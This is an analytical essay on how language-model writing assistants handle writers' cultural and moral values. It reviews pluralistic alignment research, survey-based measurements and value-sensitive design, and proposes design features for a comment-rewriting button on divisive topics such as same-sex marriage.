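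Regional training has worked better elsewhere. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared Llama 2 with AceGPT, a version trained further on Arabic and English text. With Arabic prompts, AceGPT's answers exactly matched those of Egyptian participants 30.6% of the time, compared with 23.3% for Llama 2. On the American survey, in English, AceGPT matched participants less often than Llama 2 did, at 29.9% compared with 37.4%. Regional training can therefore help, but the Indian results show that building a model in a country doesn't guarantee that it will reflect the views of people there.

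### Three kinds of pluralism

The methods so far try to give a model the values of one group. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, instead ask how a single system could serve people with conflicting values. They define three kinds of pluralism:

- **Overton pluralism:** The model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is some evidence for it, though not conclusive evidence, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
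- **Steerable pluralism:** The model faithfully reflects a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a philosophy or a particular value.
- **Distributional pluralism:** The model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

Asked about same-sex marriage in India, an Overton-pluralist model would set out the main positions in one reply. A steerable model would argue from whichever position the user named. A distributional model would oppose same-sex marriage in some replies and support it in others, in the same proportions as Indians do.

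Steerable pluralism is the closest to what a writer wants from a rewrite, and Sorensen and colleagues list writing assistance among its uses. An Overton-pluralist reply could help someone who is still making up their mind, but rewriting a firm comment that way would dilute the writer's view with other people's. Much depends on what the model is steered towards. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural prompting and personalization as steerable pluralism, although a country and a person are very different targets.

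*Modular Pluralism* (2024) offers a way to build all three. Its developers fine-tuned six small "community models" on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American news and social media. Each one comments on the user's question, and a large general model then uses the comments differently depending on the goal. For Overton pluralism, it summarizes them all. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on that. For distributional pluralism, it works out a set of answer probabilities *d*ᵢ from each comment, and the system combines them as

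*d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

where the weights *w*ᵢ are the communities' shares of the population.

In one test, the model had to judge whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could do either. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 60% to 73%, a clear gain in the ability to reason from a value someone else has chosen. The Overton results improved a great deal in relative terms, but from a low base. With ChatGPT as the general model, replies covered 29% of the values on a reference list, and 38% after the developers added community models for the continents.

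The general model also still controls what goes into the final reply. Only about half of the community models' comments were reflected in that reply, and about a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. A view that already gets little attention may therefore be lost in the summary. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the separate summarizing step by training one small model to give several perspectives.

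Adding communities is easy in principle because nobody has to retrain the large model. On international survey questions, the original system improved the fit to American opinion by about 26% and to Nigerian opinion by about 9%. Adding a model of African culture narrowed the remaining gap for Nigeria and Kenya by 7% on average. But a single model for all of Africa is an even cruder stand-in for a person's culture than their country is.

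### Preference data from several countries

Developers train chatbots on people's choices between candidate answers, but they learn little from those choices if the answers are all alike. Suppose someone writes about a loss and wants a reply that draws on their faith. If every candidate reply is secular, their choice can't express that preference.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, examined how common this problem is. The researchers showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several replies to everyday requests, written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then sent the same requests to 21 models. The range of values in the models' English replies covered the preferences of only 41% of participants, and sets of four replies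 usually included none that expressed traditional values.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask a model for "four responses that represent diverse values" instead of sampling four replies independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. Training on choices among replies from one model prompted this way worked better than training on choices among ordinary replies from 21 models. They used the method to collect Community Alignment, a published dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

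This corrects a fault in the data behind many models. However, people were choosing what they wanted a chatbot to tell them, which may differ from what they would want to post under their own name. A religious person might like a secular answer to a travel question and still object to a tool that removes mentions of God from their comment on marriage.

### An average that represents almost nobody

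Suppose a survey asks 100 people in a country whether same-sex couples should be able to marry, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). 72 people answer 1, 4 answer 2 and 24 answer 5. The average is

(72 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 24 × 5) / 100 = 2

A model that always answers 2 matches the country's average, so it would get a perfect score in a comparison of averages. But only four of the 100 people hold that view. Another 72 hold a stronger view on the same side, and 24 are on the opposite side.

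The table shows how often different policies would give these 100 people a text with their own position.

| What the tool writes | Strong opponents | Mild opponents | Strong supporters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average view | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| The most common view | 100% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Each view as often as people hold it | 72% | 4% | 24% | 58% |
| The view the writer has stated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

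The third row shows perfect distributional pluralism. It would be ideal for simulating the survey, but as a writing tool it does worse overall than always siding with the majority, because it picks a view without regard to who is writing. Always siding with the majority, however, never serves the other 28 people. Sorensen and colleagues are right to recommend comparing whole distributions instead of averages, but even a perfect match wouldn't make a tool faithful to individual writers.

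Real models may be close to the first row. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the values models expressed for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, far from the survey results.

### What a label leaves out

Giving a model more detail about a person improves its predictions of their values less than one might expect. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could predict World Values Survey participants' answers to some questions from their answers to others. Given 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o was right 63.5% of the time, slightly below the 65% it would have scored by always choosing the most common answer worldwide. It scored 60.3% with only demographic details and 54.8% with no information about the person. A model trained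 for the task reached about 74%, so the answers contain useful information that the general models failed to use.

Country has the same weakness. In Shahid and colleagues' rewriting experiment, people's stance predicted the values in their comments better than their nationality did.

A country label can also introduce stereotypes. In the Indian writing experiment, some participants used a version of Sarvam-M whose prompt stated that the user was Indian. Its first suggestions for foods, festivals and public figures were always Indian, compared with 8% for foods and public figures without the label. But its descriptions still gave a tourist's view of the country, such as "spices that tell a story" and a "joyous time filled with lights and laughter", and the finished essays were no closer to unassisted Indian writing. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who describe people by more than nationality, point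 out that there is "no singular, narrow Egyptian archetype" for a model to imitate.

### From survey answers to drafts

Surveys measure the opinions a model gives when asked, but a writing tool works on text that already contains an opinion. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its behavior in everyday use, and they call for tests of cultural prompting on longer texts. Later evidence supports their warning. GPT-4 moved opponents' comments on same-sex marriage away from Tradition even though the prompt named the writer's country, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models' stated opinions only moderately predicted how the models edited posts.

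*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the language of real disputes. Its 699 statements, in five languages and from eight countries, cover LGBTQI rights, immigration, disability rights, social welfare and surrogacy. Native or near-native speakers chose them from sources such as governments, news agencies and civil rights groups, which avoids the awkwardness of translated survey questions. Models' responses differed most on immigration, LGBTQI rights and social welfare. Models also differed in what they refused to discuss, and refusals were more frequent for statements in English, including those translated into English.

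The refusals matter for equal service because a tool might help with an argument in one language and decline it in another. But *CIVICS* is a limited test of writing tools. The researchers favored sources that argue from rights, so it shows less about how models treat people who argue from religion or custom. The five people who labeled the values were all white and lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The test also covers only whether models agree with a statement or how they respond to it, not how they edit it.

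### How steady are the scores?

A model's position on a cultural map can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models the same survey questions in different formats, such as reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in that survey.

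Some researchers claimed that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. When another group tested this claim, the model showed such preferences on a scale that forced a choice, but it chose "no preference" every time the scale included that option.

The paper's test of steering is harder to interpret. When models were prompted to answer like people from 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Automatically optimized prompts cut this ratio to 1.94. The paper concludes that people from another country are a better proxy for a culture than a model steered towards it. But the human figures appear to be national averages, which naturally lie closer together than individuals' answers do. A real person from India might therefore also be far from the Indian average on this measure.

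Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the noise. They asked 12 models the ten questions behind the cultural map and calculated, for each model and question,

noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*ₛ + *σ*ₚ) / *σ*ₘ

where *σ*ₛ is how much the answer varies when the same prompt is repeated, *σ*ₚ is how much it varies between 30 versions of the prompt, and *σ*ₘ is how much the models' average answers differ from one another. The ratio was above 1, meaning more noise than signal, in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map. By comparison, naming the country had brought GPT-4o 0.85 units closer to the right place on average.

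The 42% is probably too pessimistic. The ratio divides noise by the difference between models, so it would be high if all 12 gave nearly the same answer, even if each answered consistently. Adding the two kinds of noise also overstates the total if they are independent. For example, if *σ*ₛ = 0.5, *σ*ₚ = 0.9 and *σ*ₘ = 1.2, the formula gives 1.17. Combining the two kinds of noise by the usual method for independent errors, the square root of the sum of their squares, gives 0.86.

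One of the 12 models, Llama 3.1 8B, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, so it had no position on the map. For divisive issues, this simpler finding may be more important, because a survey score can't describe how a model treats issues it declines to answer questions about.

### Missing cultures in safety ratings

Training meant to prevent harm also shapes what a tool will write, and it relies on people's judgments of which texts are offensive or unsafe. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for datasets of such judgments that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. Out of 1,062 search results, only eight qualified. (The search results were not all safety datasets, so this does not mean that fewer than 1% of datasets have the information.)

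In six of the eight datasets, raters' cultural region helped predict their judgments even after accounting for characteristics such as age and gender. For roughly 10% of the items, a general pool of raters would probably label the item safe even though people from some cultural backgrounds considered it unsafe. Models could not reliably replace raters from different cultures, but they could help identify the items on which such raters would disagree.

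This supports recruiting raters from more places, but it gives less support for treating each place as having one view. On average, cultural region accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters, and demographics accounted for a similar share. Most of the variation was between individuals within the same regional and demographic groups.

### What the methods do improve

Defenders of cultural alignment can reply that leaving a model unadjusted isn't neutral. Without a cultural prompt, GPT-4o's answers were close to those of Finns and very far from those of Jordanians. This tilt remains despite the noise in the measurements. When Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with models from the United States, Europe and China, all ten they could place were on the self-expression side of the map. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make cultural evaluation fundamentally invalid.

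The case for aligning a tool with national values is strongest when the tool has no evidence of the writer's opinion, as with autocomplete on an empty page. A Jordanian user may then be better off with a rough guess at Jordanian values than with a Finnish default. The case is much weaker for rewriting, because the draft is better evidence of what the writer thinks than any fact about their country.

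Besides opinions, culture includes festivals, forms of address and rules of politeness, which people may share even if they disagree about same-sex marriage. A country label can be useful for these. A tool that suggests Diwali to an Indian user makes a better first guess than one that suggests Christmas, even if it describes the festival blandly.

The etiquette test in *Fluent but Foreign* suggests how to make such help more reliable. Its questions came in versions that named only the country, added a value such as respect for hygiene, or spelled out the rule, for instance that people avoid eating with their left hand. The general models did better as the prompt became more explicit, partly because spelling out the rule almost gives away the answer. A writing tool is allowed to have the answer, though, and can get it by asking the writer.

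## What does value-sensitive design ask of the people who build such a tool?

Value-sensitive design requires the builders of a writing tool to find out what is at stake for people other than the writer, and to turn the answers into requirements while they can still change the tool. Writers can tell the tool what they want a comment to say, but they can't speak for the readers who will judge them by the finished comment, or for the people it is about, such as gay couples.

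Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, began developing value-sensitive design in the 1990s. Her main collaborators included the psychologist Peter Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) define a value as something people consider important in their lives, with an emphasis on what matters morally. This definition covers Tradition and Security, two of Schwartz's ten values, as well as privacy, courtesy and informed consent, which are not on his list.

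### Three kinds of investigation

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology affects and what the relevant values mean. In the empirical one, it studies those people through interviews, surveys or experiments. In the technical one, it examines which values a design helps or hinders, and what a better design could do. The team can start with any of the three, and repeats them as the results of one raise questions for the others.

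One of their examples concerns cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. The team defined informed consent by five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and a clear opportunity to agree or refuse. Judging the browsers of 1995 to 1999 by these criteria, it found that even the latest versions accepted every cookie by default and didn't explain the possible harms and benefits. The team then built better controls into the Mozilla browser. Trials of these controls led it to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent start to accept or refuse by rote. A writing tool that asked people to confirm every changed phrase would have the same problem.

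Value-sensitive design is based on the view that a technology makes some values easier to pursue and others harder, while people still decide how to use it. An office calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps colleagues hold one another accountable, but makes privacy difficult even if nobody intended that.

### People who never press the button

Direct stakeholders use the technology, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. In one project, researchers put a screen in an office that showed workers a live view of the plaza outside. The people crossing the plaza didn't know they were on camera, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them. Men in the plaza were more concerned about where the images might appear than men who watched the screen, but women's answers did not differ in this way. The office workers' opinions were therefore an unreliable guide to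 those of the people in the plaza.

Friedman and Hendry define stakeholders by role because one person can have several. A gay man might write a comment, read the replies, and belong to the group being discussed. Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and Hendry advise giving priority to people the technology affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat.

Suppose a platform adds a button labeled "Make this constructive" to a public thread about same-sex marriage. The writer finishes a draft, presses the button, and can post, edit or discard the new version. The table lists the main roles.

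| Role | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Values at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers with a firm view, for or against | A clearer comment | A weakened or reversed argument | Autonomy, identity, freedom from bias |
| Writers with a qualified view | Help with a complicated point | Loss of the qualification | Autonomy, identity |
| Writers using a second language | More fluent prose | Changes they find hard to check | Usability for everyone, informed consent |
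| Readers | A calmer thread | A false idea of what others think | Courtesy, trust |
| LGBTQ people | Fewer insults | Hostile claims in respectable wording | Dignity, welfare |
| Religious people whom comments describe | Fewer insults | A caricature of their faith in respectable wording | Dignity, Tradition |
| People who comment without the tool | More civil replies | Seeming less educated by comparison | Freedom from bias |
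| Moderators and the platform | Fewer complaints | Abuse that is harder to spot | Accountability, calmness |

Supporters and opponents share a row because they have the same values at stake in the tool, even though they disagree about marriage. Opponents face more risk, however, because GPT-4 changed the values in their comments far more than in supporters' comments. A team would therefore need to interview many people from both groups.

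The analysis should also include people who use the tool in ways its builders didn't intend. Someone could write an abusive comment and use the tool to get it past the moderators. The tool would do what that person wants, but the people the comment attacks would be worse off than if the moderators had recognized and removed the original.

### A precedent from city planning

The UrbanSim software, which Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe, predicts how a region will develop over 20 years or more under different policies. The people who use its results disagree, often strongly, about roads, housing and open space. The UrbanSim team distinguished the values the project would support from those that only some stakeholders held. The team committed the project to fairness, accountability and democracy, and decided not to favor or rule out any group's other values in advance. Residents could choose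 which measures to judge a plan by, such as how much rural land it would convert to urban use.

This decision affected the software itself. Some residents cared most about being able to walk around their neighborhood, but simulating walking requires a more detailed map than simulating car traffic. With a coarser map, the software could not have simulated walking, and these residents' concern could have dropped out of the debate without anyone rejecting it. A rewriting tool can exclude a value in the same way if its builders' idea of a constructive comment leaves out appeals to religious tradition.

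The designers' own convictions are another source of bias. Friedman, Hendry and Borning report in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (2017) that UrbanSim's designers leaned towards protecting the environment, so the project held regular design reviews to make sure it treated aims such as economic development even-handedly. A team whose members mostly support same-sex marriage would need a similar check. Its reviewers should include people who would notice when the tool has turned a faith-based objection into a general remark about equality.

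The team building the button could adopt the three tests as the project's own values: fidelity, equal service, and fairness to the people written about. The writers would still decide for themselves whether same-sex couples should be able to marry.

### Where the values conflict

Friedman and Hendry prefer the term "value tensions" to "trade-offs" because designers who expect a trade-off tend to assume that one value must be sacrificed. According to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel has used a Dutch sea defense as an example of how to avoid such a sacrifice. The original plan was to close off the Oosterschelde estuary with a dam, which would have protected the land but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem. After fishermen and environmental groups objected, engineers designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather.

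Some of the tension between fidelity and civility has a similar solution. A tool can remove an insult from a draft and keep the objection, as in "Legalization would upset our culture," which is both civil and faithful to the draft. But anger is sometimes part of what a writer means. If a woman writes furiously that the law kept her from her dying partner's bedside, a calm version may misrepresent how much the issue matters to her.

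Rewording cannot always resolve a conflict between the writer's voice and the dignity of the people discussed. If a draft's main point is that gay people are a danger to children, the tool can make the wording gentler, but the claim is still demeaning. An acceptable rewrite would have to drop the claim, and would then no longer be faithful to the draft.

Ease and ownership (the feeling that the text is one's own) are in tension because people press the button to save effort, and checking the result carefully takes effort. The cookie project suggests that asking for more checks will not necessarily help, and that a tool should interrupt people only for changes that matter.

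Friedman and Hendry advise looking for a course of action that people with very different convictions can accept for different reasons. For example, people who want to save money and people who want to protect the environment can agree on a device that runs the dishwasher when demand for electricity is low. Similarly, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage might agree that the button must never change a writer's stance, because each side wants to protect its own comments.

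### Dams and flows

A team can choose among possible features with a method called value dams and flows. The team first removes every option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects to (the dams), then gives priority to the remaining options that many people welcome (the flows). Past projects have set the threshold for a dam at around 7% to 10% of stakeholders, but Friedman and colleagues say the right figure is an open question.

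One project used the method at a large software company, for a system where engineers shared code and answered each other's questions. Its survey covered software features and also management policies, such as whether contributions should count in performance reviews. The team building the button could likewise ask about the platform's rules, such as whether the tool is on by default.

For a divisive issue, it matters whether the percentage is calculated for the whole sample or for each group. Suppose a survey of 200 Americans includes 20 who oppose same-sex marriage, and 12 of those 20 strongly object to a feature that nobody else minds. They are only 6% of the sample, so a 7% threshold would not rule out the feature, even though 60% of the opponents strongly object to it. Calculating the percentage separately for each group would prevent this, but the survey would need more opponents, because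 in a group of 20, two people are 10% and would be enough to exceed the threshold.

The method can also eliminate too many options. Some gay readers may strongly object to any tool that helps people argue against same-sex marriage, while some opponents of same-sex marriage may strongly object to a tool that refuses to help them. If both groups exceed the threshold, the only option left is to keep the button off such threads. Friedman and Hendry accept this kind of result and say a team may reasonably decide to wait or not to build a tool at all.

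### From values to testable requirements

The instruction "respect the writer's autonomy" is too vague to test. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, Van de Poel (2013) proposes a hierarchy that runs from values at the top, through norms, to design requirements at the bottom. A norm is what designers should do or avoid in light of a value, and a requirement specifies how that norm applies to a particular technology.

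IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on farming technology, uses autonomy as an example. One possible norm is not to steer users' decisions, and the requirements include showing users their options, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The guidance points out that moving from value to norm to requirement involves translation, not deduction. The same norm applies to the button, but the same requirement could violate it. If the button responded to a comment on marriage by listing the arguments on each side, it would steer a writer who only wanted help with the wording.

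For the button, the hierarchy could look like this:

| Value | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Keep the writer's position | Readers who don't know which text is the draft see the same stance in both, with fewer than 2% of rewrites failing |
| Identity | Keep the writer's reasons and add none | Coders find every value from the draft in the rewrite, and no new reasons or concessions |
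| Freedom from bias | Serve all sides equally well | Every limit holds separately for supporters, opponents and people with qualified views, in each country and language |
| Courtesy | Make the manner more respectful | Readers rate the rewrites as more civil than the drafts, whichever side the writer is on |
| Dignity | Add no contempt | Reviewers from the group discussed find no demeaning claim that was absent from the draft |
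| Trust | Don't mislead readers about the writer | Readers judge the writer's stance and confidence at least as accurately from the rewrite as from the draft |
| Informed consent | Make sure writers know what they approve | When testers plant a changed stance in a rewrite, nine in ten writers notice it before posting |
| Informed consent | Leave writers free to refuse | The platform ranks comments no lower for being written without the tool |

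The numbers are only examples, and a team would have to choose and defend its own. Those numbers should depend partly on which changes writers mind, since the British writers disliked seeming more extreme but liked seeming clearer. The dignity requirement covers only what the tool adds, so it doesn't settle how to handle a draft that is already demeaning.

Writing the requirements this way also shows how much testing they need. If 2% of rewrites changed the writer's stance, the chance of finding none in *n* rewrites would be 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 149, so a team would need 149 rewrites without a failure to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 2%. Testing three stances in two countries would take six such sets, or 894 rewrites. At the 12.7% rate that Shahid and colleagues found in their 2025 study, about 19 rewrites in each set would fail.

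### Whose values, and who decides?

Friedman and colleagues give teams a starting list of 13 values that technology often affects, and they describe it as incomplete. Some of the values concern a person's own life (welfare, autonomy, identity, privacy and calmness), and others concern how people and institutions treat one another (courtesy, trust, accountability, informed consent and freedom from bias). The rest are property, usability for everyone and environmental sustainability. The list includes courtesy but not tradition, faith or family, so a team that treated it as a checklist could easily build a button that leans the same way as GPT-4's rewrites.

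Critics have also questioned the claim that some values are universal. Friedman and colleagues argue that a value can be universal while its concrete form varies. Inuit families living in igloos, for example, had conventions that protected privacy without separate rooms. In 2012, Borning and Michael Muller urged advocates of the method to moderate this position and put their lists of values in context. Borning had himself co-written the text that made the claim.

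Friedman and Hendry reply that without any list of values, each project would have to start from nothing, and it would be harder to justify spending time and money on values. They take no definitive position on whether universal values exist. They also concede that most of the work has taken place in the United States and Europe, and ask how a method that treats stakeholders largely as individuals would suit communal or hierarchical societies. That remains a serious gap for a tool meant for both India and the United States. But proof that some values are universal would not settle much on the marriage thread, because both sides may value family and dignity and disagree about what these require.

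Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected in 2009 that designers who begin with their own list of values will build systems that suit the list rather than the people affected. They wanted designers to put more effort into discovering local values first. Friedman and Hendry answer that value-sensitive design never prescribed an order and that several projects began with fieldwork. Many publications now describe the researchers' background, as Borning and Muller recommended, so that readers can tell the designers' views from the participants'.

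These replies deal with who gets a hearing better than with who has power. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that the method has not explicitly addressed differences in power, and they leave the final decision on value tensions to the designer. A gay couple in Lucknow could explain to an interviewer exactly what they fear from the button, and the platform could launch it anyway. (Public consultation on a model's values is one attempt to share that decision.)

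Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that finding out what people value does not establish what is right, and that value-sensitive design needs an explicit ethical theory. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren made a similar case in 2018. Without such a theory, a team has no principled way to rank the values it collects or to decide, for example, whether a gay reader's dignity should come before an opponent's chance to be heard.

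Friedman and Hendry leave the choice of ethical theory to each project. One team used the ethics of care to design robots for elderly people, and another used just war theory for a missile system's controls. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an empirical study, found that different ethical theories draw attention to different aspects of a technology, and recommends using several. Using several would help a team notice more of what is at stake, but the theories may still rank the values differently.

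The objection is sound, and counting stakeholders' preferences doesn't answer it. Adopting an ethical theory wouldn't end the dispute either, because people who disagree about same-sex marriage often disagree about ethical theory too. UrbanSim's approach may be the most workable for a tool that both sides will use: commit to a few values about how the tool treats people, and leave the rest to its users. This is still a moral commitment, and someone who believes that every argument against same-sex marriage demeans gay people will reject a button that faithfully improves such arguments. The team can at least state its commitment openly, so critics know what to challenge.

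### When the behavior is learned

The cookie project's team could change the code that accepted cookies, but a team that builds on a language model mostly writes instructions and observes the results. GPT-4's developers never wrote a rule to replace Tradition with Universalism, so the button's team has no such rule to delete. The technical investigation becomes more like an empirical one, because the team studies the model's responses to many drafts and estimates how often it fails.

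The developer may have trained the same model to write cover letters, recipes and computer code acceptably too. A company that adds a writing button to its comment box usually has no part in that training. It can adjust the prompt, check the output and choose another model, but the values it is trying to correct come from the developer's decisions. Under value-sensitive design, builders should consider values early, but the developer has already made the most important early decisions by the time the company's team starts work.

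In a 2021 paper on applying the method to AI, Steven Umbrello and van de Poel warn that a system that learns may change in ways that remove the values its designers built in. They therefore extend the design process to the system's whole life, with monitoring and redesign after release. They also distinguish values that a design must respect from values that it should promote. For the button, a team could require the tool to respect the writer's stance and the dignity of the people discussed, and to promote civility as far as those limits allow. That would give fidelity priority over civility, although the distinction does not determine which value belongs in which category.

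Even a model that does not learn from its users can change when its supplier releases a new version, and results for the old version may not hold for the new one. UrbanSim's team ran a set of tests whenever someone submitted a new version of the software. The button's team could likewise test its 894 drafts after every change to the model or the prompt. UrbanSim's tests ran automatically, but judging whether a rewrite has kept the writer's stance takes human readers, or a classifier whose errors the team has measured against human judgments. With three readers for each rewrite, every update would require 2,682 new judgments for the stance requirement alone.

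## Which design features would serve writers with different values?

Without retraining the model, a company can still decide what the writer does before the model generates text, which of the model's texts the writer sees, and what appears next to them. Researchers have tested some of these features, at least in part. Others are still proposals, including several in a 2026 paper by Shahid and colleagues.

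### Writing a draft first

A writing tool can keep its AI button inactive until the writer has produced a draft. Shahid and colleagues required a draft first in their 2025 experiment, and they suspect this is why the finished comments were no more alike than comments written without AI.

Stronger evidence comes from Röttger and colleagues, who randomized what the model received. AI assistance distorted readers' impressions of the writer about half as much when the model had a full paragraph as when it had only a rating or bullet points. But all the writers wrote a paragraph, even when the model never saw it, so the result supports giving the model the whole draft but doesn't show whether drafting first keeps writers from adopting the model's opinions. Neither experiment compared drafting first with autocomplete.

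Having writers draft first is one of the better-tested features, since both experiments concerned divisive issues, but it isn't enough by itself. All the comments that GPT-4 rewrote for the 2026 study began as human drafts, averaging 66 words, and the model still replaced many of the opponents' values. Drafting also takes effort, which some people use the tool to avoid, and it is harder in a second language. A tool could accept drafts in Hindi or Tamil, which would preserve the writer's reasons but add a risk of translation errors.

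### Keeping the original

A platform can easily let writers keep their original wording by showing the draft beside the rewrite and letting them post the draft unchanged with one click. Argyle and colleagues tested this option in chats about gun laws, where people sent their own words instead of a suggested rewrite about a third of the time.

The feature protects only writers who notice a problem. The British writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues saw both versions and mostly preferred the AI paragraph, even though it tended to make them seem more extreme.

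Platforms may also worry that writers will put back the harshness the model removed. In Shahid and colleagues' 2025 experiment, writers who edited the model's rewrites made them less positive (from 0.78 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1) and slightly more toxic (from 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). These averages come from only ten edited comments. The edited comments were still less toxic than the average first draft in the experiment, which scored 0.18.

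### Offering several rewrites

A tool can offer several rewrites that take the same position but differ in tone, or in which of the writer's reasons comes first. The gun-law experiment tested a version of this, with three rephrasings of each message, but didn't check whether the rephrasings kept the sender's stance.

Offering more rewrites doesn't make them more faithful. Suppose each rewrite has a 12.7% chance of changing the writer's opinion, the rate in the 2025 experiment, and that errors are independent. With three rewrites, the chance that all are wrong falls to 0.2%, but the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 33% (1 − 0.873³). Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a qualified view once may well do so again. Either way, the software should discard unfaithful versions before showing the writer a choice.

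The main drawback of offering several versions is the time it takes to read them. People in a hurry may take the first acceptable version, so a tool that always put the most conciliatory one at the top would nudge them towards the middle ground.

### Telling writers which values the assistant holds

Shahid and colleagues say platforms should disclose the values built into their models so that users can understand why their text changed. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of disclosure in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They asked GPT-4o 15 World Values Survey questions on social values, trust, security and religion, and put its typical answers in a bar chart.

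The experiment had 149 participants from India and the United States, who each wrote two short texts with autocomplete from GPT-4o. One group saw no chart, and another saw a chart of the model's answers to survey questions before writing. A third group answered the survey questions first and then saw the chart. The last group also answered the questions, and saw their own answers beside the model's.

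People who saw the chart without first taking the survey got 24% of their text from the model, compared with 36% for the group that saw no chart. The other two groups that saw a chart showed no significant drop. The paper's headline 20% reduction in reliance on the AI is an average across all three.

Even the one significant result is uncertain. The analysis treated each person's two texts as independent, so its sample size was 158 texts instead of 79 people. If people relied on the model about equally in both texts, the *p*-value would be about 0.04, above the study's threshold of 0.0167.

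The paper also reports that texts by people who saw only the chart were less alike, with an average similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.53 without a chart. But in the two groups that took the survey first, the texts were more alike than without a chart, at 0.58 and 0.60. The researchers tested only for a decrease in similarity, so their analysis could not detect an increase.

It isn't clear that people were reacting to the values themselves. Gao and colleagues found that most of the model's suggestions were neutral on the values shown in the chart, so the chart may just have reminded people to write for themselves. That would fit the finding that 60% of the texts in the successful group contained specific personal details, compared with 39% in the group without a chart. However, people whose social values differed more from the model's relied on it less.

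The experiment's topics were food, festivals, celebrities and a request for leave, so it provides little evidence about divisive issues. On political topics, the pop-up warnings in the British study made no clear difference. Using less of a model's text doesn't necessarily protect a writer's opinion, because a single accepted sentence can reverse a comment. Disclosure is easy to add and may be worth having for its own sake, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it to preserve a writer's stance.

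### Confirming the stance and main claims

Before rewriting a draft, a tool could list the draft's position, qualifications and main reasons. The writer would correct the list, and the tool would check every rewrite against it.

The evidence for this is indirect. In both studies by Shahid and colleagues, the prompt included the writer's reported stance, but GPT-4 still changed people's opinions, so giving the model a confirmed stance is unlikely to be enough on its own. Checking the result may help more. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 kept the assigned stance more often when it checked its work and used more reasoning effort, although that test had no human draft.

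A model-written summary could mislead the writer just as a rewrite could. To reduce this risk, the tool could ask for the writer's position before showing its own list. The question should leave room for a qualified view.

Clarifying questions will annoy people whose drafts are already clear. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about group discussions, suggests asking people to clarify their preferences when the system is very uncertain about them. A writing tool could do the same. It should delete the answers afterwards, because a stored list of someone's views on homosexuality or Islam could put that person in danger if the wrong people obtained it.

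### Marking changes of meaning

Ordinary change tracking shows which words differ, so a small but important change, such as a deleted "not", can be hard to spot among larger, harmless ones. A tool that marked changes of meaning would instead show which claims the model had dropped, added, weakened, strengthened or reversed.

The software would need to compare the draft and the rewrite in both directions. If a claim in the draft doesn't follow from the rewrite, the model has dropped, weakened or reversed it. If a claim in the rewrite doesn't follow from the draft, the model has added or strengthened it. A check for contradictions alone would miss an added "I agree that", like the one in the work by Kambhatla and colleagues.

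LinkedIn's proofreader shows that a commercial product can let people review individual changes, but it marks changes in wording rather than meaning. Neither the proofreader nor the British study, in which general warnings failed, shows whether marking changes in meaning would work. False alarms would be a serious problem, because writers who see too many will probably start approving every change.

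### Sliders for values

Shahid and colleagues suggest letting users adjust how much a rewrite emphasizes different values, for example by turning Tradition up or Universalism down. Their study didn't test this, and the example they cite is a set of Intel sliders for filtering abuse in online games, which is a different task from changing what a person appears to believe.

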